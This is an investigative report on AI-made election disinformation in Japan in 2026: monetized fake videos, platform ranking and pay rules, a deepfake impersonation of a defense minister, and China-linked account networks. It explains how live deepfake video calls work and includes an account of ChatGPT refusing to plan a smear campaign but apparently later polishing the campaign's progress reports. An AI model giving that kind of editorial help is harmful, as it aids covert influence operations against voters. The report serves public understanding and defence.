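In the April report, a former civil servant in his 60s explained how he came to make anti-Chinese videos. He had started with videos about the baseball star Shohei Ohtani, which earned about 300 yen in advertising per thousand views, and he had to follow news about Ohtani's team every day to make them. Anti-Chinese videos earned about 1,000 yen per thousand views, and more viewers watched them to the end. He earned about 600,000 yen a month in his best months, according to Global Times (2026). He had never visited China but said he disliked Chinese people. CGTN (2026) also covered the interview but left out the words "per thousand views", so its version seems to say that a whole video earns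 1,000 yen.

Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which has an interest in publicizing the story, but Japanese reporting supports the main points. In *Videos plagiarised, reposted with false subtitles claiming Japan's 'Ryukyu belongs to China'*, Yasuda and Hamada (2026) of the Yomiuri Shimbun described a Tokyo company that advertised for writers and editors of "anti-China" videos. In the job description, the company asked for invented Chinese troublemakers who get what they deserve. It admitted posting a video with false content and told the newspaper that YouTube is for entertainment and needn't be entirely accurate. The freelance site that carried the advertisements blocked them in early December 2025. China Daily's *Who is behind the anti-China campaign in Japan?* (2025) identified CrowdWorks, a large Japanese freelance site, as a host of similar listings.

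These accounts are good evidence that money can determine what a video is about. The former civil servant switched to a subject that paid more than three times as much, and the younger man made whatever the scripts called for. Another man in his twenties noticed orders shifting from praise of Japan to criticism of China in autumn 2025, after Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan damaged relations with Beijing. Personal conviction also played a part, since the former civil servant disliked the people he portrayed and some job advertisements asked for applicants who felt the same way.

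The evidence relates only indirectly to the election. None of these men described making campaign videos, and their business relied on channels that posted steadily for months. Someone who uploads a single fake of Noda and Saito to X may have a different motive.

### How a clip finds an audience

YouTube, TikTok and X each choose most of what a user sees with a recommendation system, software that ranks posts by how the user is likely to react. A political clip typically spreads through such a system as follows:

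1. The system estimates how likely a particular user is to watch the clip, finish it, like it, comment on it or share it. It combines these estimates into a score and ranks the clip against others.
2. The clip goes to a fairly small audience at first. If those people react strongly, the system raises its estimates and shows the clip to more people with similar tastes.
3. The views bring advertising income if the account qualifies for it. They also bring followers, who give the next clip a larger first audience.
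4. Other creators notice the view count and copy the subject, the title or the whole script.

X published part of its ranking code in 2023, and the central calculation was simple. The system multiplied the probability of each reaction by a fixed weight and added the results:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) + …

A reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a like. If 4 percent of users liked a sober policy clip and 0.2 percent replied to it, those reactions would give it a score of 0.02 + 0.027 = 0.047. If only 2 percent liked a provocative fake but 1 percent replied, many of them to complain, it would score 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.145, about three times as much. The formula also gave large negative weights to reactions such as reporting a post, which would lower the score of a fake that many people reported. X has changed its system since then, and the weights it used in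 February 2026 may have been different.

DFRLab found an example of the copying in step 4 when it studied AI-generated Canadian news channels in 2025. Three channels posted videos with the same title within a few days, using slightly reworded versions of one script. The most successful drew 220,000 views.

### Payment and AI rules

The three platforms pay in different ways. The table gives the main rules as they stood in 2025.

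| | YouTube | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of pay | 55 percent of advertising revenue on ordinary videos; for Shorts, 45 percent of the creator's allotted part of a shared pool | A rate per qualifying view on original videos longer than one minute | Engagement from X's paying subscribers |
| Main thresholds | 1,000 subscribers, plus either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days | 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days | A paid subscription, a minimum following and 5 million impressions in three months |
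| AI labels | Creators must disclose realistic synthetic or altered scenes | Creators must label realistic AI-generated content | No general duty to label; X may label or remove deceptive media likely to cause harm |
| Mass-produced content | Earns no advertising revenue | Unoriginal or low-quality videos earn no rewards | Rules against spam apply |

YouTube's labeling rule covers what viewers see and hear, but creators don't have to disclose that AI wrote the script, title or outline. In July 2025 YouTube updated its payment rules to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content". DFRLab noted that the company had not explained how it would treat a video narrated entirely by AI. A channel of AI-generated grandmothers would probably need a label if the women looked real, and its eligibility for payment would depend on how repetitive YouTube's reviewers found it.

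The thresholds make quick money less likely. The dancing CRA broadcast drew more than 1.6 million views on X, well short of the 5 million impressions an account needs, so a new account with no other popular posts would have earned nothing from it. A 30-second joke on TikTok is too short to qualify for payment. People who run established channels and post often, such as the makers of the anti-Chinese stories, are more likely to earn advertising income. For everyone else, a viral fake initially brings attention, which may lead to money later.

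### What six million views could earn

The channel of AI-generated grandmothers drew nearly six million views, but its earnings are unknown. The former civil servant's two rates suggest roughly what an established channel might earn from an audience of that size. On production costs, *動画1本5000円、日本右翼がAIで嘘を大量生産* (2026) gives a price of 5,000 yen for a 30-second AI video that falsifies wartime history. The article appeared on 人民網日本語版, the Japanese-language site of China's *People's Daily*. It attributes the price to the Asahi's investigation but surrounds it with Beijing's claims about the Japanese right, so the figure is only a rough guide.

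| | At 300 yen per thousand views | At 1,000 yen per thousand views |
|---|---|---|
| Income from six million views | 1.8 million yen | 6 million yen |
| Left after paying for 10 videos | 1.75 million yen | 5.95 million yen |
| Left after paying for 200 videos | 0.8 million yen | 5 million yen |
| Views one video needs to cover its cost | About 16,700 | 5,000 |

At CGTN's exchange rate, the income would be between about $11,000 and $38,000. Even the least favorable case in the table leaves a profit. A creator who does all the work alone would save the 5,000 yen per video and would mainly need time and software subscriptions.

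The real figure could be much lower. The man may have quoted his rates before YouTube took its share, in which case the creator's income would fall to 990,000 yen at the low rate and 3.3 million yen at the high one. He made narrated stories, and Shorts usually earn far less per view. A new channel that posted only Shorts would have earned no advertising revenue from six million views, because it needs 10 million to qualify.

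Low costs also let a creator make many videos without knowing which will succeed, because each failure loses little money. *Behind "AI slop"* (2026), an account of fieldwork among Chinese creators from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, reports that a typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week. Some earned between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month.

### What the 2.8 billion views were

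The Asahi counted about 90,000 election videos with 2.8 billion views, which shows how large the audience for political video had become. The count covers only YouTube and includes speeches, news clips and commentary, and the published totals do not separate out AI-made material. It also leaves out the views that the dancing broadcast and the elderly women received on X.

The 90,000 videos averaged about 31,000 views each. A few very popular ones raise that average, and most probably had far fewer views.

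**Official videos and advertising.** The LDP's video message from Takaichi reached 100 million views in about ten days. The fastest Japanese music video to do so, Yoasobi's "Idol", took 35 days, according to Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026). The LDP's channel had only about 196,000 subscribers, and its previous record was about 22 million views. Paid promotion probably explains part of the jump, as Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026) noted. JCA-NET guessed that so many views could have cost hundreds of millions of yen, but had no figures for the party's spending. The LDP uploaded the video on 26 January, the day before official campaigning began, so the Asahi's count may not include it.

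Other parties also pay for attention, and some earn money from it. *Japan Opposition Sanseito Spends Big on Google Ads in 2025* (2026) reported on the spending, and *Merchandise, YouTube Revenues Buoy Japanese Political Parties* (2026) reported on the income. The two were published a day apart in November.

Anonymous creators accounted for 55 percent of all views of election-related videos, according to a Nikkei investigation cited by Sawa and Saisho (2026) in the Reuters Institute's annual profile of Japanese media. This group includes people who post excerpts from real speeches under a pseudonym as well as people who invent scandals, so the figure does not measure how many views went to fakes. Parties and news organizations together accounted for less than half of the views.

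The most popular video about Takaichi in the Asahi's analysis was a YouTube Short about an incident at a handshake event. In it, a supporter pulls her hand hard, and she later holds up her taped fingers and says she is fine. Financial News reported that the video had more than 5.8 million views when the Asahi counted, almost as many as the grandmother channel's total. Takaichi had in fact hurt her hand and canceled a television debate because of it.

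Nobody has published a total for AI-made election videos on YouTube. The known cases each drew millions of views at most, a very small part of the Asahi's total of 2.8 billion. Journalists surely missed others, but that total can't show how many.

### Ranking, demand and advertising

Many accounts of the election blame the platforms for the spread of fakes. A Japan Times report summarized by Business & Human Rights Centre attributed the surge in fakes to easy-to-use AI and the chance to make money quickly, and noted that YouTube and TikTok reward accounts that attract many views. Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan, who studies online information, told the Asahi that the "attention economy" makes anger and resentment profitable.

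The anti-Chinese videos support this argument. The former civil servant said that they held viewers longer and earned more, so he changed what he made. Payment based on viewing time gave him a reason to produce hostile stories whether or not the platform wanted them. His account doesn't show that ranking brought those stories more viewers than would have sought them out anyway.

JCA-NET argued that without profit-driven platforms the LDP could not have gained its huge audience and turned it into votes. It did not measure the effect of ranking, and its main example is a video that the party apparently paid to promote. Advertising can show people a video even if the recommendation system would not have recommended it.

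Good evidence suggests that demand for videos about Takaichi came first. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the political data site Senkyo.com found that views of YouTube videos about her far exceeded those for any single party from July to November 2025. When she took office in October, YouTube interest in her was three times as high as interest in Sanseito during its summer surge. That was months before anyone knew there would be a February election. Katsuhiro Yoneshige, who heads the news company JX Press, told the Asahi that YouTube has many conservative viewers and that a single popular person can draw as much interest there as a whole party.

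The tone of the videos also suggests that YouTube's system amplified what viewers already felt about each politician, rather than simply favoring hostile videos. The Asahi found that about half of the 100 most-viewed videos about Takaichi showed her positively, while 80 percent of the top videos about the CRA were negative. In 2024, 80 percent of the equivalent videos about Shigeru Ishiba were also negative, although he too was an LDP prime minister. If the system simply pushed hostile videos, Takaichi should have fared about as badly as Ishiba.

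Sanseito's experience is harder to interpret. Bernama reported that its leader, Sohei Kamiya, said his crowds were bigger than in 2025 but the party's posts "don't spread at all", and its reach on X had fallen to about a third of earlier levels. This could be explained by a change in how X ranks posts, Takaichi's appeal to the same conservative audience, or an election system that made it hard for a small party to present star candidates. Kamiya's crowds were committed supporters, so their size is a poor measure of demand among everyone else.

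Demand and ranking also reinforce each other, so their effects are hard to separate using view counts alone. Supporters watch a clip because they like its subject, their reactions lead the platform to show it to others, and creators respond by making more. To measure the effect of ranking, researchers would need to give similar users different feeds, such as one ranked by engagement and one in order of posting, and compare how many fakes each group saw. No one has published such an experiment from the Japanese campaign. The available evidence suggests that which politicians benefited depended largely on demand, while ranking and payment made it worthwhile for creators to keep making the clips.

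### Enforcement and calls to suspend payment

No reliable public totals exist for how many AI-made election videos YouTube, TikTok and X labeled, removed or stopped paying for in Japan during the campaign. The freelance site that blocked the "anti-China" job advertisements took the clearest action against commercial producers, under a guideline against work that could mislead people about facts or manipulate their perceptions. Blocking advertisements makes it harder to hire strangers, but a company that already has editors can keep making videos.

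Yamaguchi urged the platforms to monitor false information more closely and consider suspending payments to accounts that spread sensational claims, especially during elections. A Change.org petition with 35,605 verified signatures calls for suspending income from all political videos during campaigns. Its organizer argues that this would help make elections fair and transparent without suppressing free speech.

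The broader measure would be simpler to apply, since nobody would have to decide within 12 days which videos were false. But it would also take income from independent journalists and honest commentators when voters most need them. Neither version would stop people who make fakes as a joke or to help a party. A creator could also use the campaign to gain followers and earn money from them once payments resumed. A suspension would work best against producers like the former civil servant, who changed subjects when another paid better.

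## The impersonation of Defense Minister Koizumi and Surfshark's warning

In late January 2026, Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi warned the public that callers were using AI to impersonate him on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Koizumi is the son of a former prime minister and one of the LDP's best-known politicians, so most people in Japan would recognize his face and voice. The callers approached people privately, so the fraud could succeed without views, shares or advertising income.

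### The calls on WeChat

A caller posing as Koizumi's secretary first contacted the target, then connected them to a video call with an AI-generated Koizumi, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonation of Japanese Defense Minister Prompts Warning*. The entry dates the case to 29 January, two days after official campaigning opened. Several people received suspicious calls, and police became involved.

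Much else about the case is unclear, including when the calls took place, who received them, what the callers wanted, whether anyone lost money and whether police identified a suspect. The OECD classifies the harm as economic in its entry on the case but gives no amount. AI wrote the entry's summary and its explanation of the harm, so the classification is weak evidence that anyone lost money.

An impersonator may be after money, but some want access to accounts instead. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with a deepfake of the company's finance chief, according to *インシデント 634* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. The cryptocurrency analyst Mai Fujimoto lost control of her X, Telegram and MetaMask accounts through a Zoom call with a purported deepfake of someone she trusted,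 according to the same database's *Incident 1111*.

Impersonating a defense minister could also help someone obtain sensitive information. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1141* describes an impersonator who used a cloned voice and AI-written messages to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June 2025. The impersonator contacted at least five senior figures, including three foreign ministers, reportedly to gain access to information or accounts. Whether Koizumi's impersonators had a similar aim depends largely on whether they called people like defense contractor executives or people like retired shopkeepers.

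The callers may have been looking for people with family or business ties to China, since most people in Japan use Line, not WeChat, for everyday messages. The choice of app is only weak evidence, though, and does not establish the callers' nationality or location.

The secretary probably made the story more believable. Japanese politicians' secretaries handle much of their contact with supporters and businesses, so a call from one would not seem odd. A secretary can also do most of the talking and explain that the minister has only a minute, which leaves the fake Koizumi less time to make a mistake. Investment fraudsters also use fake assistants. Fukui Prefecture's 2026 consumer bulletin describes a person who answered an advertisement for a celebrity's free investment seminar and then heard from someone claiming to be the celebrity's assistant.

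### How a live deepfake call works

In a live deepfake call, software changes a caller's face and voice while the caller is speaking. The process has four main stages:

1. **Samples.** The software needs pictures of the person to imitate and a recording of their voice. A little of each is enough, and a minister's press conferences supply hours.
2. **The face.** The impersonator sits in front of a camera. In each frame, the software finds the impersonator's face, estimates the angle of the head and the positions of the eyes and mouth, and draws the minister's face in the same position. It then matches the lighting and blends the edges. At 30 frames a second, it has about 33 thousandths of a second for each picture.
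3. **The voice.** Other software takes the impersonator's speech in very short pieces. It keeps the words and timing but changes the sound of the voice to resemble the minister's. This takes a moment, so the sound may lag slightly or drift out of step with the lips.
4. **The call.** The altered picture and sound enter the calling app in place of the ordinary camera and microphone signals. The app transmits them normally. A genuine WeChat or Zoom call is therefore no proof that the person on the screen is genuine.

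Hong Kong police have warned that cheap tools can swap faces in real time, according to the South China Morning Post's *Deepfake warning is a timely wake-up call*. A Japanese case suggests that an impersonator needs little private material. Someone posing as Kenbun Yoshii, a Tokyo chief executive, attended an online job interview with a résumé that matched Yoshii's real education and career. After watching the recording, Yoshii thought the impersonator had used AI with photos and videos of him from the internet, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report in the AI Incident Database. When he asked for information on X, many people replied that an applicant with his name had approached their companies too.

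A fraudster can fake a video call without live substitution by playing a prepared deepfake, blaming a bad connection when the target asks a question, and returning the conversation to the "secretary". This is easier than live substitution but can't produce a real exchange. The OECD's account of the Koizumi calls does not establish which method the callers used.

Police can also find it hard to tell how a fraudster made a fake. In August 2026 Osaka police released part of a video call in which a fraudster posed as a police officer. Investigators believed the man on screen might have been a completely different person whose appearance AI had generated or altered, according to News On Japan's *AI Deepfakes Behind Fake Police Scams*.

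### Checks that expose a false caller

The most reliable check is to end the call and contact the person another way. Someone who hears from "Koizumi's secretary" can look up the number of Koizumi's office independently and ask whether the office called. This works even if the fake looks perfect, because the impersonator doesn't control the real office's telephone.

The target has to find the number independently. Kyoto police warned in April 2026 that fraudsters can make a real police station's number appear on the recipient's phone. The police advise people to ask for the caller's name and department, hang up, confirm the official number and then call it. Pressing "call back" in the same messaging app may reconnect the target to the fraudster. The same can happen when calling a friend's account that someone has stolen.

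Other checks are useful but less dependable:

- **A question only the real person could answer.** Copying a voice does not copy a person's memories. The question has to concern something private, because an impersonator can look up a politician's career during the call. It is also of little use to someone who has never met the politician.
- **A password agreed in advance.** Families and companies can choose one that never appears online. A stranger who receives a call from a minister has no such password.
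- **A request to move.** Turning sideways or passing a hand in front of the face can make a poor face swap flicker or slip. Better software copes with both, so a clean picture does not show that a caller is genuine.

Fukui Prefecture's bulletin points out that a caller's knowledge of personal details is not proof either. It recommends calling the consumer hotline (188) or the police advice line (#9110) before doing what the caller asks. Japanese police never show a badge or an arrest warrant over a video call, so anyone who does is an impostor.

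All these checks take time, which fraudsters try not to allow. Impersonating a minister helps them rush people, because many would feel rude hanging up on a cabinet member. A real minister's office would have little reason to object to being called back.

### Surfshark's figures

Surfshark sells virtual private networks (VPNs) and other privacy and security products, and publishes research on deepfakes. Its main election study before the Japanese vote, *Global map* (2025), appeared on 29 July 2025, about six months before the Koizumi calls became public. Its earlier *Deepfake statistics in early 2025* (2025) covered which public figures deepfakes had targeted, and its later *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) covered fraud losses.

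| Published | What Surfshark counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Deepfake incidents in the news since 2017 | 143 involved politicians; 14 percent of those were fraud |
| July 2025 | Countries where the media had reported an election deepfake since 2021 | 38 countries |
| November 2026 | Deepfake incidents in the news since 2020, and the losses reported for them | 2,430 incidents, of which 768 were fraud; $3.91 billion in losses |

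None of the three studies mentions Japan or Koizumi. It is unclear whether Surfshark issued a separate warning about the February 2026 election, so the July 2025 study is best read as a general warning about elections.

In that study, Surfshark found election deepfakes in only two of the countries ranked 11th to 20th by population, Turkey and Germany. Japan is in that group, so Surfshark had evidently recorded none there. But during the upper house campaign that ended nine days before the study appeared, a Constitutional Democratic candidate had complained about an AI-generated imitation of their voice. Surfshark may have finished collecting reports before then or missed the Japanese coverage. Either way, a country's absence from the list did not mean its elections were free of deepfakes.

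According to the study's headline, election deepfakes "reached 3.8B people", but that figure is the combined population of the 38 countries, including people who never saw a deepfake. By the same method, one fake clip in Japan would have "reached" about 123 million people. Even the dancing CRA broadcast drew only a small fraction of that many views.

The November 2026 figures are more relevant to the Koizumi case because they cover fraud. They count incidents that appeared in news reports and add up the losses those reports gave, so they leave out frauds that no journalist covered, and incidents with no published loss add nothing to the dollar total. Surfshark drew the incidents from three databases, including the OECD's. The Koizumi case may therefore be one of the 2,430 incidents, and if so, the total isn't independent evidence about it.

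Surfshark's totals also depend heavily on which databases it uses and how much they record. In April 2025 it counted 150 deepfake incidents for 2024, using two databases. By November 2026 it had added the OECD's database, and its figure for 2024 was 399. Later additions to the original two databases may explain some of the difference.

Surfshark recorded 25 cases of fraud by video call, 3 percent of the deepfake fraud incidents in its data. Losses totaled $363 million, an average of about $14.5 million per case, compared with about $1.9 million for the 93 cases that began with an ordinary phone call. The average is a poor guide to what a private person might lose, because the large losses came mainly from companies and victims of romance scams, and journalists are more likely to report a spectacular theft. Surfshark's category also includes prepared video played during a call, as well as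 live face-swapping.

Surfshark recorded 24 percent more deepfake incidents in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, but reported losses fell in every quarter after the end of 2025, from $1.26 billion to $206 million. Some recent losses may not be known yet, and a few very large frauds could also explain the peak, so neither trend reliably shows an ordinary person's risk.

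Surfshark sells VPNs and has a commercial interest in making online threats seem serious. A VPN encrypts a user's internet traffic and hides their network address, but it would not help someone who accepts a call from a fake minister. Surfshark's advice for avoiding such fraud does not require its products. Tomas Stamulis, the company's chief security officer, tells people to look for the usual flaws in picture and sound. He also tells them to be suspicious of urgent messages, requests for money and unusual means of contact, and then to verify the contact through a trusted channel. Japanese police recommend essentially the same check, which is more useful than inspecting the picture.

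### A private fraud during a public campaign

The OECD's entry treats the Koizumi calls as a possible case of election interference because someone used AI to impersonate a politician during a campaign. The evidence for that label is thin, since nothing in the entry suggests that the callers mentioned a candidate, a party or the vote. The calls also have no known connection with the online videos that, according to a magazine report relayed by CGTN, attacked Koizumi in the 2025 LDP leadership race. Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi Faces Challenges from Defamatory Video Scandal* (2026) reports that Takaichi denies her campaign was behind such videos.

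A private call can deceive voters. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, automated calls with an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote, an example Surfshark included in its July 2025 study. Those callers were trying to change who voted. If Koizumi's impersonators wanted money, passwords or information, they could have made the same calls when there was no election.

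Fraudsters were already using footage of Japanese ministers before news of Takaichi's plan for a February election broke on 9 January. On 7 January, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara warned of a YouTube video that used footage of his press conference to promote a fictitious investment. No one had reported a loss, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Spokesman Warns of Fake Video Misusing His Image* (2026). On 28 January, the prime minister's office warned of fake versions of its website that used clips of Takaichi to promote fraudulent investments and collect personal information. Jiji Press' *Japan Prime Minister’s Office Warns of Fake Websites* (2026) reported that some people had submitted their details, but officials had not confirmed any financial damage.

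The problem continued after the vote. On 7 August 2026, a Cabinet Secretariat official told a government meeting that losses from investment fraud on social media had risen by about 50 percent in 2025 and that impersonation advertisements using deepfakes were spreading rapidly. The same day, seven ministries and agencies asked large social media companies to do more against such advertisements, according to the Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026). These figures and requests concern advertisements rather than video calls, but they show that fraudsters also impersonated famous people outside election periods.

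The campaign may still have helped Koizumi's impersonators. Politicians' offices contact many supporters before a vote, and a minister traveling between speeches has a plausible reason to make a short video call. Someone who believed the call might also have thought less of Koizumi if he seemed to ask for money. But any harm to his reputation would have been limited to the people who received calls and those they told.

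Fact-checkers can do little about this kind of fake. They can compare a viral clip with the original broadcast and publish the result, but a private call may leave no recording, so the recipient has to verify it, preferably before sending anything.

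## China-linked accounts that targeted Prime Minister Takaichi

Hundreds of anonymous accounts on X attacked Takaichi. About two weeks after the vote, the business newspaper Nikkei reported that some 400 of them had links to China and posted in coordination. It judged their effect on the election to be limited.

### Nikkei's 400 accounts

Nikkei's investigation appears to have started from hashtags. Slogans such as "Takaichi Sanae, traitor to the people" began to spread on X after news of an early election broke in January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*, a summary of Nikkei's findings. Nikkei traced the slogans to accounts that gave almost no information about their owners and posted similar material. At least 76 percent of the accounts were created in December or later.

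The accounts posted most heavily around 19 January, the day Takaichi announced the election, so much of the activity came before official campaigning opened on 27 January. By 4 February, four days before the vote, X had frozen or restricted more than 40 percent of the accounts, but well over 200 could apparently still post freely. X's reason for acting is unclear, and it may have been enforcing its spam rules without deciding who ran the accounts.

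Many posts tied Takaichi to the Unification Church, a religious movement with close links to the LDP. Those links became a scandal in 2022, when the man who killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe said his motive was his mother's large donations to the church. Whoever ran the accounts was therefore exploiting a controversy that already divided Japanese voters.

AI's role in the operation is poorly documented. Nikkei mentioned AI videos as a sign that the methods were becoming more sophisticated. OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026), an AI-written database entry, instead describes AI-generated images and states that the campaign harmed the public by manipulating opinion. The entry offers no evidence of that harm, and Nikkei's assessment suggests otherwise. It is unclear how many of the posts contained AI-made material or how many views the 400 accounts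 drew.

### Two more networks

On 23 February the Yomiuri Shimbun published an analysis by Japan Nexus Intelligence, a company that studies online information. The analysis described about 3,000 X accounts, all created between 19 and 24 January. About 1,000 of them posted criticism of Takaichi and her government in Japanese and English, and the other 2,000 shared it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election*. Some posts claimed that she was buying votes from the Unification Church, and others that her policies were raising social security costs for young people. Each account posted very little. A company official suggested that the operators had spread the posts across many accounts because X can lock an account that posts a lot of similar content.

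The third investigation came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that focuses on threats to US security. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes more than 330 fake accounts, active from December 2025 to February 2026, and divides them into six clusters. The largest, with 151 accounts, targeted Americans. Only one cluster focused mainly on Takaichi, portraying her as corrupt and militaristic. It consisted of 35 X accounts and nine channels on the blogging site Tumblr, according to Reuters.

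The accounts Nikkei counted and those in the Yomiuri report used the same platform in the same weeks and shared the church theme, so adding the two totals could count some accounts twice.

### Signs of a Chinese origin

Investigators first have to show that accounts belong together. The accounts in the Yomiuri report appeared within six days and had names that followed one pattern of katakana and Chinese characters, with some accounts posting and others sharing. These are good signs of a common operator, but they don't show the operator's nationality. Asia News Network reported that a cybersecurity company found about 9,400 accounts with bot-like behavior around Japan's July 2025 election, and anyone in Japan with some money and software could have run accounts like those.

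Evidence of a Chinese origin has to come from other details.

| Sign | What it supports | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward, translated-sounding Japanese; simplified Chinese characters in hashtags | The writer worked in Chinese | Chinese speakers live in many countries, and an impostor can plant such errors |
| Images from Chinese blogs and state media | The operator follows Chinese sources | Anyone can copy a public image |
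| X's location data showing Hong Kong or a Chinese Android app | Someone ran the account from there | FDD found this for only "several" accounts, and a VPN can hide a user's location |
| Most activity during Chinese business hours | The operators had office jobs in that time zone | Several other countries share those hours |
| Messages that match Beijing's positions | The operator shares Beijing's aims | Sincere critics may hold the same views |
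| Tactics seen in earlier Chinese campaigns | The same people, or people trained alike, were at work | Others can imitate a published method |

An account that poses as American looks suspicious if it posts mainly during Chinese office hours, which fall at night in the United States. This pattern adds little evidence against an account that poses as Japanese, because Japan is only one hour ahead of China and office workers in the two countries keep nearly the same hours.

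Political themes are also weak evidence of a link to China, because many Japanese voters disliked Takaichi's defense policy or wanted answers about the Unification Church. If investigators collected accounts by hashtag alone, they would include some of these voters.

The signs are more convincing together. A real voter might open an account in January, write clumsy Japanese or borrow a picture from a Chinese website, but hundreds of unconnected people would be unlikely to do all three in the same week. A Chinese origin is the most likely explanation for the accounts in the Yomiuri report. FDD likewise called its network "very likely Chinese". The evidence on the 400 accounts Nikkei reported is harder to assess, because the published summary describes how they resembled one another but not what tied them to China.

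### The plan against Takaichi that ChatGPT refused

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published on 25 February, describes what the company could see of the activity of a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement.

In mid-October 2025, shortly before Takaichi became prime minister, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. She had recently criticized China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts:

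- Post and amplify negative comments about her.
- Attack her position on immigration, partly by emailing Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents.
- Use fake accounts and recruit real internet users to stir up anger over the cost of living.
- Accuse her of far-right links.
- Direct public anger at US tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China.
- Spread favorable accounts of life in Inner Mongolia.

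ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same operation, by then under way without ChatGPT's help. The report covered the first five parts of the plan but left out Inner Mongolia. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the user repeatedly edited such updates with ChatGPT, so the model seems to have helped with some of the operation's paperwork. OpenAI later banned the account.

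The progress report included an unusual hashtag that meant roughly "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October. Someone had made one meme by adding Takaichi's picture to a photograph of the head of Issuikai, a nationalist group, with the claim that the two had met in secret. A Pixiv account posted five cartoons under the hashtag and labelled four of them as AI-generated. OpenAI did not think its own models had made any of this material. A version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese appeared in November, and one YouTube channel used both versions with the same video.

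OpenAI also found an X account that linked the hashtag to older activity. In January 2025 the account posted nine hostile replies to "Teacher Li", a Chinese dissident whom Chinese public security forces had targeted before. It didn't post again until 19 November, when it posted five attacks on Takaichi with the hashtag. People can sell or lend accounts, but this history is more specific evidence than a resemblance in style.

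Axios says the campaign probably went ahead with Chinese AI models running on local computers. OpenAI's evidence for this is weaker. The user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Anyone can download these models and run them privately, without an account that the developer could ban, so a refusal by one company's chatbot is a limited obstacle to an organization with other tools.

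All the activity that OpenAI traced took place in October and November 2025, before the February election was called. The plan's topics also did not include the Unification Church, one of the themes Nikkei described. OpenAI's case is therefore good evidence that someone was already running an operation against Takaichi, but it does not show who ran the 400 accounts.

### "China-linked" and state-directed

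An account is "China-linked" if evidence connects it with people, places or material in China. It is state-directed only if a government body ordered, paid for or ran it. The accounts Nikkei reported on could have been run by a police unit, a private contractor or nationalists acting on their own. Language errors and posting times cannot show which of these ran them.

OpenAI's evidence comes closest to showing state direction, because the user described the work as a participant and a rare hashtag in the user's report turned up online. But OpenAI gave little detail about how it had tied the user to law enforcement, and it wrote that it could neither prove nor disprove all the user's claims. The user was also writing progress reports for superiors, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

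FDD's case for a connection with the Chinese state relies partly on the network's resemblance to "Spamouflage", a long-running operation also known as Dragonbridge. In August 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to DFRLab's *Japan's technology paradox* (2025), Meta removed thousands of accounts, part of a network spread over more than fifty platforms. If FDD's match is correct, state involvement is more likely, but the match depends mainly on tactics and themes, which other groups can share.

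The Chinese state also criticizes Japan openly. The Strategist's *Normalising disinformation* (2025) presents research by Japan Nexus Intelligence and ASPI, an Australian think tank, which found that Chinese state media and diplomats had stepped up this criticism in 2025. Embassy accounts are openly run by the state, but such public messages make covert accounts harder to attribute because a private nationalist can copy an official's arguments.

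In a larger study, the Yomiuri and the Japanese company Sakana AI used the timing of posts on X and the Chinese platform Weibo to look for signs of state direction. The posts included about 400,000 critical of Japan. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*, the Yomiuri and Sakana AI concluded that a large campaign had begun six days after Takaichi's November remark about defending Taiwan. One hypothesis was that China had used those days to settle on a common strategy. Sakana AI (2026) says its system generates many hypotheses, which human analysts then narrow down. The delay could mean that the Chinese government was preparing its response, or that a public argument took a few days to grow.

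The Chinese government denied involvement. On 26 February, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not familiar with OpenAI's allegation and saw no basis for it, The Edge Singapore reported. A day later she called it completely groundless, according to Jiji Press's *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, also called FDD's analysis groundless and told Reuters that China opposes the use of fake accounts to manipulate opinion. In their reported remarks, neither spokesperson addressed the hashtag, the location data or any other specific evidence.

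### Reach beside the campaign's other fakes

The China-linked posts had very small measured audiences. The best-known AI videos of the election campaign reached far more people, and their anonymous makers have no known foreign connection.

| Material | Reported views |
|---|---|
| Most-viewed "symbiont" video on YouTube, autumn 2025 | 4 |
| Most-viewed "symbiont" meme on Pixiv, autumn 2025 | 108 |
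| Post from FDD's network accusing Takaichi of being in a cult | More than 1,000 |
| Dancing CRA broadcast on X | More than 1.6 million |
| Elderly women praising Takaichi on X | 1.84 million |
| Channel of AI-generated grandmothers on YouTube | Nearly 6 million |

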